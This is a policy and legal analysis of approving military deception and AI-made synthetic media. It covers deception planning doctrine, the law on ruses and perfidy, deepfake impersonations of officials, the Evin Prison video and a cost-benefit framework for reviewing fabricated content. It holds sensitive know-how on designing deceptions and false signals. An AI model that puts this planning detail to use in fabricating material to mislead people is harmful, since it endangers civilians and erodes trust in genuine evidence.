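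A better plan is to sort the messages by the harm they could do before sampling. Suppose 200 of them tell recruits how to leave the group. A random sample of 300 messages would include about 12 of these, and even if all 12 were sound, about one in five of the 200 could still be faulty. Staff should therefore read all 200 and sample only the messages about pay. They should also choose the sample themselves, because a supplier could pick its best work.

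The calculation covers only a finished batch. When the system answers people who write back, its replies are new messages that nobody has sampled, so it needs separate approval to send them. The commander should also decide beforehand what happens if the sample contains a fault. If one message in the sample of 300 is bad, the upper limit on bad messages in the batch rises to nearly 80, and correcting that one before release leaves any others in place.

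## Approving a military deception plan

Suppose a commander intends to attack in the south and wants the enemy's armoured reserve to stay in the north until it is too late to interfere. The deception plan succeeds only if one enemy general keeps his tanks where they are, whereas an information operation can succeed by changing many minds slightly. The approving authority has to judge what that general will do if he believes the deception, and who else might act on it.

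### Working backwards from the enemy's decision

The main public American guide is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, which replaced a 2012 edition. It summarises deception as "see, think, do", meaning that the target sees something, believes it is genuine and acts on that belief. Planners work through these stages in reverse, starting with the goal, which is an advantage for their own side, such as superior numbers on the southern road. The objective is whatever the enemy must do, or fail to do, to create that advantage. In the publication's example, the enemy holds an armoured reserve out of the fight for the first 36 hours. The target is the person with the authority to move the reserve.

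Planners then ask what that person would have to believe. They write this belief as a short story in the form of an intelligence estimate his own staff might give him, for example "the main attack will come in the north, and the movement in the south is a diversion".

The signs that support the story come last. Fuel trucks driving north, for example, have no effect until an enemy sensor or informant notices them and a report reaches the general. Doctrine calls this route a conduit. Anyone along it may summarise, doubt or distort the report. Planners also have to hide or explain the real signs of the southern attack, such as bridging equipment that would be useless in the north. Most of the signs the enemy sees should be true, because his staff will check them against each other.

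Suppose the false signs have an 80 per cent chance of reaching the general, a 70 per cent chance of convincing him if they do, and a 60 per cent chance of making him hold the reserve if he is convinced. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent. The general might hold the reserve anyway, but a commander whose attack fails unless the deception works is taking a large risk.

The commander approves the concept first and the detailed plan later. Military lawyers must take part in the planning. A separate joint instruction requires higher-level approval for some means of deception. Planners should drop any deceptive event whose performance and effect they cannot check.

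### What AI can do at each step

| Step | Work that AI can assist | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and objective | Comparing how different enemy moves would affect the attack | Which enemy action to seek, and whether the advantage is worth the risk |
| Target | Mapping who reports to whom | Whether this officer controls the reserve, and what else he controls |
| Belief and story | Drafting versions and simulating reactions | Whether the story is lawful, and what else he might do if he believed it |
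| Signs | Producing radio traffic or images, and finding contradictions | Which signs to allow, and who else will see them |
| Timing | Sending approved signs in sequence | Whether conditions still match those at approval |
| Checking | Searching reports for the enemy's response | Whether the enemy believes the story or is pretending to |
| Ending | Listing false items still in circulation | When to stop, and whom to tell |

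Simulating the target is the most ambitious of these uses. The Atlantic Council's *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare* predicts that AI will soon be able to simulate an adversary's reasoning in real time, if developers constrain and validate it carefully. It cites early evidence that language models pass false-belief tests, for example by recognising that a person will look for an object where he wrongly thinks it is. Passing these tests doesn't show that a model can predict what a particular general will do with his tanks, and it might instead imitate a stereotypical officer from his country. Staff could reasonably use a simulation to find reactions they had overlooked, but they shouldn't treat its output as a probability.

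The U.S. Army's *FM 3-13.4* (2019), a manual for deception planners, states that the means of deception may change over generations while the principles of planning stay constant. AI mostly fits that description because it makes false signs easier to produce. But software can also compose new signs after the commander has approved the deception story, which the commander will not have seen.

### A commander or a population

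Doctrine separates deceiving a commander from influencing a population. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that messages to foreign audiences are generally truthful because the audience has to trust later messages, not because of a legal or policy restriction. The audience must be able to verify these messages, while a deception only has to be believable to its target. Truthful leaflets about arriving reinforcements can support a deception, but planners have to consider that people may lose trust in whoever wrote them.

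Synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered, blurs the distinction between military deception and information operations because it often reaches a general through public channels. One of the publication's examples of a simple conduit is a television camera whose pictures reach the target at home by cable, but anyone else watching that channel sees them too. A false order on a military radio net has few listeners, while a fabricated video on social media may deceive a million people before it reaches the general. A reviewer should therefore ask who will believe the material, whatever target the plan names. If many civilians will, the plan also needs the checks that apply to an information operation.

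### The law on ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to trust that the law of war protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. The standard examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The article permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Price (2020) points out that the law defines a lawful ruse negatively, as a deception that is not perfidious and breaks no other specific rule.

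Articles 38 and 39 contain some of those other rules. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce, and unauthorised use of the United Nations emblem. Article 39 forbids using a neutral state's flags, insignia or uniforms, and forbids using the enemy's during an attack or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. A force can break either article without hurting anyone, so a false Red Cross signal is unlawful even if it only gains time.

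American doctrine differs from the protocol in places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention killing or wounding by perfidy, but not capturing. Their ban on "fighting in the enemy's uniform" is narrower than article 39. But they forbid a force to feign non-hostile relations for military advantage, even if nobody is hurt, partly because such tricks make peace harder to restore. According to *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024), Marine Corps doctrine states that the line between legitimate and illegitimate ruses "sometimes blurs".

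American doctrine also prohibits deception activities that explicitly or implicitly target, mislead or try to influence Congress, the American public or the American news media. Staff must review every activity to eliminate, minimise or mitigate the possibility of such influence. This review is a formality for a decoy in a wood, but some Americans will almost certainly see a video posted online. Because the rule allows staff to mitigate the possibility of influence rather than eliminate it, the reviewer must decide how much exposure is too much. The prohibition does not mention allied parliaments or foreign civilians.

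### Where lawyers disagree about deepfakes

A deepfake, synthetic media that imitates a real person or event, has no special status under these rules. The Lieber Institute's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* says that deepfakes that mislead enemy forces are almost certainly lawful unless they amount to perfidy. Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* also applies article 37 directly, and describes one of its hypothetical deepfakes as a clear case of perfidy. It notes that the Tallinn Manual classifies disinformation as a ruse when it gives an adversary a false picture of events.

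Deceiving civilians is more contentious. The Lieber Institute article argues that using a deepfake to influence or deceive them is likely to be unlawful, and cites the protocol's duty of constant care (article 57(1)) and its ban on terrorising civilians (article 51(2)). Neither rule bans all lying to civilians. A false report that a market has closed, for example, threatens nobody and might endanger nobody. The University of Birmingham's *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict* argues that the protocol is poorly suited to modern disinformation, because the rules on ruses and perfidy concern a military opponent. IPRI's *Digital Deception in Warfare*, from a Pakistani research institute, argues that the lack of explicit rules on AI leaves loopholes. That complaint is persuasive about civilians but weaker about soldiers, since faking a surrender is equally perfidious whether the white flag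 is real or generated by AI.

Lawyers also debate perfidy that harms nobody. If soldiers fake a surrender and their ambush misses, article 37 may not apply, because they have not killed, injured or captured anyone. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, argues that the attempt should be an offence, to strengthen deterrence. His approach would suit synthetic media, which a force can send to thousands of soldiers before anybody knows whether it has worked.

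A newer question is whether deceiving a machine can count as perfidy. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026), published by the Lieber Institute, describes a convoy whose vehicles transmit humanitarian codes and match entries in a protected registry. An AI surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, and a second automated system withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy launches an attack that causes casualties. Price holds that perfidy requires human confidence, so it would be doubtful whether this case qualifies if no person looked at the classification. Excluding such cases would reward armies for deceiving the most automated opponents. Article 38 may avoid the problem, because it prohibits deliberate misuse of a recognised protective signal whether a person or a machine receives it.

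### Four proposals

In a fictional example, staff planning an attack in the south propose placing forty inflatable tanks in a northern wood while software generates the radio traffic of an armoured brigade. The approving authority should accept the plan, because decoys and misinformation are permitted ruses and the deception does not depend on the enemy trusting in any legal protection. The approval should keep the tanks away from villages and set the radio scripts in advance. Otherwise, software designed to produce realistic traffic might add a call for a medical helicopter, and a false medical signal could breach article 38. The enemy's reaction remains uncertain. The opposing general may hold his reserve in the north, as the planners intend, or he may conclude that the brigade is about to attack and strike first.

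Another proposal would use a synthetic copy of an enemy colonel's voice to order his battalion away from a bridge. This can also be approved, provided a person checks the route for refugees before releasing the transmission. Armies have long used the enemy's passwords and words of command as ruses. The deception relies on the battalion believing that its colonel is speaking, not on its trust in protection under the law of war. A video would be harder to approve because it would show the colonel in uniform, and lawyers could argue about whether showing a picture of an enemy uniform counts as "using" it under article 39.

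The order's content also matters. The Express Tribune's *Deepfakes and the changing face of war* says that it would clearly be perfidy to ambush troops after showing them a fabricated video of their commander ordering them to surrender. Killing soldiers who have laid down their arms is a crime in any case. If the attackers captured the troops and treated them properly, the trick would probably be lawful, because the soldiers would receive the protection they expected. Some lawyers may disagree, and a commander would need specific legal advice before trying it.

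The authority should refuse the third proposal, to fabricate a radio message and video of a friendly company surrendering and then ambush the enemy soldiers who come to accept. Feigned surrender is a textbook example of perfidy, and this ambush would almost certainly qualify. A milder version might use the false surrender only to delay the enemy for an hour, with nobody hurt. Article 37 may not prohibit that version, but a white flag in the video would raise a question under article 38, and American doctrine forbids feigning non-hostile relations for advantage. Both versions also create the same practical risk that the enemy will fire on the next company that really does surrender.

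The last proposal is a synthetic news broadcast announcing a ceasefire from midnight, so that enemy sentries relax before an attack at dawn. This also deserves a refusal. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare gave broadcasting a non-existent armistice to the enemy as an example of treachery. Civilians would see the broadcast too, and families might leave their shelters and be on the roads when the attack begins, which is hard to reconcile with constant care for civilians. It is less clear whether a ceasefire hoax with no attack after it would be lawful. Lawyers who think the protocol protects civilians broadly would probably call it unlawful, while others could find no clear breach. Whichever view is right, an approving authority can foresee that both sides will distrust the next genuine ceasefire.

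### How an approved plan goes wrong

Operation Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings of June 1944, is the best-known successful military deception. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it threatened invasions through Norway and the Balkans to divide German attention, and persuaded the Germans that any landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. An invented army group under General George Patton appeared to be waiting in south-east England. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings, although historians disagree about how much of that delay the deception caused.

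The Allies had advantages that few planners can expect. British intelligence controlled the German agents in Britain, and codebreakers read enough German messages to see whether the deception was working. It succeeded, but Allied aircraft bombed the Calais area heavily, partly to support it, and killed French civilians.

Other deceptions mislead the side that makes them. Under doctrine, commanders are to identify and isolate the false information a deception produces, so that their own staff do not use it by mistake. This is difficult because secrecy limits knowledge of the whole plan to a few people. AI tools that combine many sources could make it harder. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an intelligence official describes a picture for operators that draws on dozens, if not thousands, of data sources and updates every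 15 minutes. The invented northern brigade could appear on that picture before anybody in the deception cell noticed, and an allied commander who saw it might count on the brigade's help. A small group with full access should therefore check what the shared systems show, and the authority should decide beforehand which allies to tell.

Civilians may also act on the deception story. Refugees who hear that the main attack will come in the north may flee south, into the real attack. The planners did not intend to deceive them, but they could have foreseen the movement. A rule that stops the deception when civilians move is useful only if someone is watching for that movement.

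A deception may also continue after it has served its purpose, for example if the radio software keeps transmitting after the southern attack has succeeded. Doctrine requires a termination plan that protects the command's long-term as well as short-term interests. When an operation uses synthetic media, staff need to stop posting and keep a record of every fabricated item, so that they can recognise one that resurfaces months later in an intelligence report or a negotiation.

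A deception plan fails most dangerously when the enemy believes it too fully, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "catastrophic success". In their example, a small unit uses decoys to imitate a large force, and the enemy launches a spoiling attack to disrupt the offensive it expects. The unit then faces a far stronger attack than it can withstand. If the two sides are not yet at war, the same mistake could start one.

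Able Archer 83 is the usual example of how dangerous such a misreading might be. In November 1983, amid severe tension, NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising the Western alert in response. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Some historians argue that Soviet leaders never seriously expected an attack.

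Able Archer is indirect evidence because it was an exercise, not a deception, but a force faking preparations for war would deliberately produce many of the same signs. Perroots could also choose restraint because he had time to think. He might not have had that time if two automated systems had each been raising their own side's readiness in response to the other.

### Bradley's warning and the case for deception

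Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a symposium in Honolulu on 19 August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He said doubt about what is true would affect operations and the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or defend against an attack. His staff had played tricks on him with AI-made content that outsiders probably could not have distinguished from real content.

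The claim about a large conflict appears in the headline of the Defense One article, but none of Bradley's quoted words go that far. The missing step may be that an adversary expects a weak response, and so is more willing to attack, if governments cannot agree on whether an attack has happened. This is plausible, but Bradley cited no case in which a fake had led to fighting. *The Warrior Spirit* (2026), a summary of his speech by the Global SOF Foundation, an organiser, concentrates on cooperation with partners and mentions neither deception nor a large conflict, although it is short and promotional.

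Another speaker, Brigadier General Michael Rose, who commands US special operations forces in the Pacific, said that American conventional superiority pushes adversaries towards irregular strategies, according to Global SOF Foundation's *Many Hands in Motion* (2026). *A Pacific conflict may not look like conventional war, SOCPAC commander says* (Hlad, 2026) reports the same theme. If Rose is right, AI-enabled deception may lead to many small confrontations more often than to one large war, and somebody could still misread a feint in any of them.

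The case for deception is that it can shorten wars and save lives. If the enemy is guarding the wrong beach, fewer soldiers die in the landing. Major General Jeffrey VanAntwerp told the same symposium that digging in and deception were "back in a big way" against autonomous systems. An inflatable tank that draws a drone strike may save a crew. Neither claim comes with figures, and nobody can know how the Normandy landings would have gone without the Bodyguard deception. Still, it would be unreasonable to forbid decoys because other people make fake videos. Bradley was concerned with trust in information, which a dummy tank hardly affects.

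The argument is weaker before a major war has begun. Suppose a feint during a limited border clash would save 100 lives on average, but a misreading could start a war that kills 100,000 people. If the chance of that war is 0.1 per cent, the expected deaths equal the expected lives saved. No staff can estimate the chance of a misreading that precisely. In 1944 the great powers were already fighting without restraint, so Bodyguard could save a great many lives without the risk of starting a larger war.

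In a crisis, an authority should be much more reluctant to approve a deception that makes an attack look imminent than one that hides where troops are sleeping. Concealment is also dangerous, because an enemy who sees too few defenders may be tempted to attack.

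## Weighing the cost to diplomacy and national reputation

To negotiate, governments must be able to tell whether a message really comes from the other side and have some reason to believe it. AI-generated content can undermine both. An adversary may use it to forge a president's words or imitate a minister on a call. If a state makes forgeries of its own, other governments may later doubt its genuine statements, and the approving authority has to weigh that damage against what the operation would gain.

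### Forged statements

In 2017, several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar after a computer hack spread false quotations from its emir (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023, *Deepfakes and International Conflict*). This is one of the clearest cases of a forgery with diplomatic consequences, and it predates today's tools. Those states had quarrelled with Qatar for years, so the quotations were probably more a trigger for the confrontation than its underlying cause.

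In December 2026 a much cruder forgery caused a diplomatic row. Russian media circulated a supposed transcript of a call in which Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, discussed prolonging the war in Ukraine until 2029. It had first appeared in Japanese and English on a blog with no earlier posts and reportedly contained several grammatical errors, according to Independent en Español's *Rusia llama a embajadores británico y francés por supuesta transcripción*. Both governments called it fake. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said he had "all grounds to believe the transcript is authentic" but offered no evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Russia summons UK, French envoys over transcript of Macron-Burnham conversation*. Russia summoned both ambassadors, and France said it would summon a Russian diplomat in return.

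The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the transcript made European participation in peace talks very problematic, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Summons UK and French Ambassadors Over Fake Macron-Burnham Transcript*. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought Russia was using the dispute to justify keeping European officials out of the talks. If so, the forgery helped Russia without fooling anyone in London or Paris, and a more polished one would have added little. The forgery's origin is unclear, as is whether AI was used to make it.

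A government can sometimes refute a fake quickly by showing the original. One AI-generated video appeared to show an Indian general saying that India was helping Israel and the United States against Iran. Free Press Journal's *Viral Video Claiming India's Support for Israel War Strategy Is Fake* reported that India's foreign ministry posted the video side by side with the real recording, in which he had talked about drones. A government can't make this comparison for an invented private call, because there is no original.

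Denials can also spread the damage. Byman and colleagues describe how, during the Cold War, American intelligence forged letters from East Germany's trade ministry and sent them to several of the country's foreign customers. The letters said that the ministry could accept no more orders. East Germany didn't know which customers had received one, so it had to send an explanation to all of them.

### Imitated officials

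In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The face and voice matched, according to Stars and Stripes (2024), but Cardin grew suspicious when the caller asked out-of-character questions about the coming US election. The caller also asked whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, adding "I need to know your answer", according to a Senate security notice quoted in Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator*.

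Cardin and his staff ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the man was not Kuleba. According to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle*, Senate security officials said the attempt stood out for its "technical sophistication and believability". Nothing in these accounts suggests that Cardin revealed anything sensitive. Kuleba guessed that Russian pranksters were responsible and said he was "99 percent sure".

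Cardin was wise to judge the questions rather than the face. In an experiment described in CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, nearly 1,300 North Americans correctly distinguished real from AI-generated media 51.2 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They did worse when the speech was in a foreign language, which diplomats often have to work in.

The impersonation of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in June 2025 was less elaborate. Somebody used AI-generated voice and text messages to contact at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor. A State Department cable, described in TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*, named no suspect but said the aim was probably to gain access to information or accounts. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official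 who said the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated". The department still warned all its embassies and consulates, and thought it prudent to advise foreign governments too.

Two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus posed as Rustem Umerov, a senior Ukrainian official, in a 17-minute call with three OpenAI officials, according to UA.News' *Russian pranksters impersonated Umerov and deceived OpenAI executives*. They kept the camera off throughout, and two of the three OpenAI officials said they had met Umerov before. The pranksters had first deceived a Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who offered to arrange the call.

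The OpenAI officials discussed the company's contacts with Ukraine's defence ministry and some executives' reluctance to see its technology used in offensive operations. The pranksters then published the recording. It is unclear whether they used AI to alter the voice, but the introduction from a trusted official probably mattered more, and software that detects fake faces would not have stopped them.

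After cases like these, careful officials check genuine messages too. They may call back on a number they already have, or ask for a code agreed beforehand. These checks take only a few minutes, but in a crisis they may delay a foreign minister's urgent warning. None of these accounts describes anyone rejecting a genuine message, so this harm to diplomacy is still mostly a prediction.

### The campaign against Iran's government

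*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced a network of more than 50 false profiles on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Almost all the profiles were created in 2023, but about 99.5 per cent of their posts date from January 2025 or later.

On 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli forces struck Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 one of the profiles posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance. Several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. From 12:36 the profiles urged people to go to the prison and free the inmates, saying the area was safe.

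Most of these appeals reached very few people, but one drew 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. No uprising followed, and Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon. Anyone who believed the assurances would have walked into a place Israel had bombed minutes earlier. Iranian authorities said the strike killed 80 people.

In August the network shared an AI-generated video in which three real Iranian singers appeared to perform a call for revolution. All three live in Iran and had spent time in prison for supporting earlier protests. The video could have exposed them to punishment.

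Fittarelli and colleagues have "high confidence" only that the network was coordinated and inauthentic, and they write that they "cannot conclusively attribute" it to a sponsor. They considered three explanations and marked each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each. They rated the likelihood of Israeli government involvement, directly or through a contractor, as high, of American involvement as medium-high and of involvement by any other government as low. These labels are best read as a ranking, because as ordinary probabilities "high" and "medium-high" would probably add up to more than 100 per cent.

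The timing of the prison video is the strongest evidence pointing to Israel, because it suggests that somebody knew about the strike in advance. The researchers concede that a professional team might have made the video quickly without knowing beforehand. The posting hours are weaker evidence because they fit a working day in both Israel and Iran, whose clocks differ by half an hour in summer.

It is hard to identify what the sponsor lost when the network was exposed, but the campaign harmed others. Even if Israel ran it alone, American officials came under suspicion for it. The network also fabricated BBC Persian reports, including one claiming that 90 members of the regime had fled. Iranians who learn of this have a new reason to doubt the BBC's genuine reports about repression.

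### Friction with allies and weaker objections

An operation may reach the citizens of an ally, as the American anti-vaccine campaign did in the Philippines. The wider relationship survived the campaign's exposure, and about six weeks later Washington announced $500 million in military funding for Manila. An adversary can also make it look as though a country has offended its allies. Byman and colleagues recall that the KGB forged American reports calling for the use of nuclear weapons on NATO members' territory, which caused widespread anger. A deepfake might do similar damage by showing a president laughing at an ally's dead soldiers.

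A state with a record of deception is also easier to dismiss when it objects to another state's deception. In February 2022 American officials warned that Russia planned to film a staged attack as a pretext for invading Ukraine. Reporters asked for proof, and the State Department's spokesman offered little beyond the warning itself. Before Russia invaded, the officials had to persuade people who remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

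A deepfake that seemed justified at the time could cause the same problem. In *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) imagine the US military proposing a fake video of Vladimir Putin boasting about how easily he fools Russians. Other officials might object that the fake would later discredit genuine American videos of Russian atrocities.

### What research on exposed operations has found

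Studies of exposed interference give mixed evidence on how much it damages a state's reputation. In 2014, a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance, the Pew Research Center surveyed opinion in 44 countries for its report *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones, but Limited Harm to America's Image*. In Germany and Brazil, the share of people who thought the US government respected its own citizens' personal freedoms had fallen by more than 20 percentage points. Brazil's president had also postponed a state visit to Washington. But overall opinion of the United States had suffered little in most countries.

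In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments to study how Americans react when they learn of foreign interference in an election. Respondents condemned the interference more, and were more willing to retaliate, when it helped the opposing party than when it helped their own. They rejected military retaliation even when their own party was the target. An interfering state may therefore divide the public it offends and avoid a united response.

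The damage may be greater where people have to act on trust. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news in propaganda against vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, 2022) compared districts before and after the disclosure. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of additional support for Islamist parties in a district. A survey of Pakistani attitudes to America would not have measured this harm to children.

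None of these three studies concerned AI-made content. Pew measured opinion after revelations about spying, Tomz and Weeks asked about election interference, and the vaccination drive used real health workers. An AI-made deception might cause more resentment, because it can show a real person saying something they never said, or less, because people increasingly expect fakes. The studies don't show which is more likely, and staff who put a number on the damage a deepfake would do to a country's reputation are mostly relying on judgment.

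### A break-even calculation

Rough numbers can still show which estimates matter. Suppose an operation would gain 10 units of advantage and has a 30 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 3 units on average. If exposure would cost 20 units, the operation breaks even when the chance of exposure is 3/20, or 15 per cent. If exposure is any likelier than that, the operation loses on average. In general:

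break-even chance of exposure = (chance of success × gain) / cost of exposure

The break-even chance doubles to 30 per cent if exposure would do only 10 units of harm, and falls to 5 per cent if it would do 60. The formula assumes that exposure does the same harm whether or not the operation succeeded, and that exposure does not cancel the gain. The second assumption would probably be false for a ceasefire obtained with a forged message, because the other side might resume fighting once it discovered the forgery.

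The damage is hard to estimate because it often appears years later and in a field that other people are responsible for, as it did in Pakistan. It is also hard to separate from the effects of other causes. An ally that refuses to share intelligence may be reacting to the deception, to a trade dispute or to a change of government at home.

The chance of exposure is no easier to estimate, because staff can count the operations that came to light but not the ones that stayed secret. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, argue that the public usually finds out. Fact-checkers may spot the fake, an agency proud of its success may leak it, or future detection software may reveal it. They may be right, although an operation can only become a famous example if it is exposed. If exposure is more likely than not, the gain in the example would have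 to exceed 33 units, instead of 10, to justify the risk.

Exposures can also be linked, which an authority who approves operations one at a time will miss. Suppose a command runs ten such operations, each with a 5 per cent chance of exposure. Judged separately, each gains 3 units and loses 1 on average, so all ten look worthwhile. But if they share a contractor and a set of accounts, an investigator who finds one may find the rest. The chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If that leads to the exposure of all ten, and the total loss is 200 units, the average loss is 80 units, against an average gain of 30.

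The person who gains from an operation seldom has to deal with the damage it does. A commander may get credit for a success within months and has often moved to another post before the operation becomes public. Reuters revealed the Philippines campaign about three years after it ended, leaving the embassy and the Philippine health authorities to deal with the consequences. If a commander counts only a tenth of the 20-unit cost of exposure, or 2 units, the operation looks worthwhile even if exposure is certain.

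### The case against one-sided restraint

Defenders of these operations reply that states already deceive each other and that rivals suffer little for it. The KGB spread the lie that the US government had invented the AIDS virus, and many people believed it. American intelligence reportedly planted notices bearing a Soviet seal in newspapers in Muslim countries, announcing celebrations of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If a democracy gives up such methods, its adversaries will probably keep using them, and the public will still be exposed to their fakes. The survey findings also support this argument, since they suggest that foreign opinion often recovers and that a public divided by interference may not demand much punishment.

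It is partly true that rivals face few consequences. The United States expelled 35 Russian officials in December 2016 over interference in its election, but that didn't end Russian influence campaigns. However, a state that relies on allies accepting its intelligence has more credibility to lose than a government that few people believe, so the consequences for its rival are a poor guide to its own. Byman and colleagues add that democracies suffer more from public deepfakes because their political systems depend on an informed public.

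A state that shows restraint also keeps many other methods, such as hiding its forces, using decoys and publishing true information that embarrasses an adversary. The defenders' argument is fairly persuasive for a false order on a military radio net during a war, where few people hear it and the law permits ruses. It is much weaker for a fabricated video released to a whole population in peacetime, when the gain is often doubtful. The Iranian campaign's sponsor ran many of the risks of a public deepfake and apparently gained very little.

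### Reviewing a deepfake before anyone releases it

Byman and colleagues proposed a "Deepfakes Equities Process" in their 2023 paper for the Brookings Institution, using "equities" to mean the interests that different parts of government have in a decision. They modelled it on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which American agencies use to decide whether to exploit a newly discovered software flaw or report it to the company that can fix it.

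Byman and colleagues describe the existing process using a document published in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw notifies a secretariat, which alerts the other participating agencies within one business day. Any of the ten agencies can claim an interest. They try to reach a consensus and vote if they can't. An outvoted agency can appeal to the National Security Council.

Under the deepfake version, any US government body that wanted to use a deepfake would have to submit it for review. The Justice Department would examine its legality, the Treasury might consider its effects on financial markets, and the Commerce Department would consider how social media companies might react. Other officials would represent the American public, and pollsters with security clearances might estimate how people would respond.

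The 2024 proposal by Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian puts a White House-run group in charge, with members from the departments of Defense, Justice, State and the Treasury, the office of the director of national intelligence, and possibly a representative of civil society with a security clearance. Their example is a deepfake meant to discredit a dictator by making a minority seem persecuted. Members of that minority in the United States might fear for their relatives and lobby the government in response to its own deepfake. An agency focused on the dictator could easily overlook these people.

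*Government Use of Deepfakes*, a CSIS paper by Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, lists seven factors for officials to consider: the deepfake's likely efficacy, audience, potential harms, legal implications, target and goal, and whether anyone could trace it to the government. The paper generally advises against using deepfakes but accepts that rare cases deserve serious consideration. The Evin video would have done badly on these factors. It went to an entire population and endangered anyone who acted on the appeals that followed, and a few dozen accounts had little prospect of starting a revolution.

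The American proposals recommend that the government create a new body. A government may have set up something similar since, possibly in secret, so a reviewer should find out whether one exists before relying on a commander's approval alone.

Under this design, a majority vote could still override the diplomats, as the Pentagon did before the Philippines campaign, so the right of appeal would matter. A slow review would be useless for a deception needed the same day, so officials might need to approve a narrow category of battlefield ruses in advance.

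The larger weakness is that the review applies only to deepfakes. People could have made most of the Philippines campaign's posts by hand, so a review triggered by deepfakes might never have covered them. A better trigger would be how many people the material would deceive and what they might do as a result.

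## Weighing the cost to public trust

A fake can damage public trust in ways that a count of the people it deceives would miss. Suppose an army fabricates a video of enemy troops shelling a hospital and releases it with an aid agency's logo. Some viewers may believe the massacre happened. Others, once they learn how easy such videos are to make, may refuse to believe a genuine recording of a massacre a month later. If the army's role comes out, people may also stop trusting the army or the aid agency.

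An approving authority has to weigh deception, loss of trust in video and loss of trust in the army separately, because any of them can occur without the others. An undetected fake may mislead a million people without reducing their trust in video or the army, while a clumsy one may mislead nobody but still make a million people doubt the next recording. The number of people who believed a fake is therefore a poor guide to whether they will accept true evidence later, and a survey showing that people distrust the army is no evidence that its fakes persuaded anyone.

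### False belief and the Iran war of 2026

Israel and the United States began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, AI-generated videos showed missiles hitting the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*. One user on X claimed that Iran had sunk the ship. US Central Command replied that "The Lincoln was not hit" and that the missiles had not come close, as Collins reports in *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation* (2026).

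The Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, published what looked like a satellite image of damage to an American radar base in Qatar. The BBC's verification team found that somebody had used Google's AI tools to alter a real image of a different place. Few readers could have checked this, and The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that real satellite images were becoming harder for the public to find.

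The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war with Iran in about two weeks (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). The count leaves out fakes that reporters missed and doesn't measure how widely each one spread. One fake video of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in over 300 posts, according to TechBriefly's *BBC Verify U.S. Iran conflict sees record-breaking deepfake content* (2026). The Cipher Brief describes all 110 as promoting Iran's side, but Thompson wrote that they covered every aspect of the fighting, and mentioned invented troops protesting against the war.

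The figure of 145 million views comes from Cyabra, an Israeli company that detects disinformation for clients. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) covers four platforms over about one week, from 28 February to 7 March. Later accounts give a longer period. Cyabra's own summary, *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, gives it as "under two weeks". J-Wire's *Iran War and AI fuel fake images* (2026) gives two weeks and attributes the views to TikTok accounts, although Cyabra had traced more than a quarter of them to other platforms.

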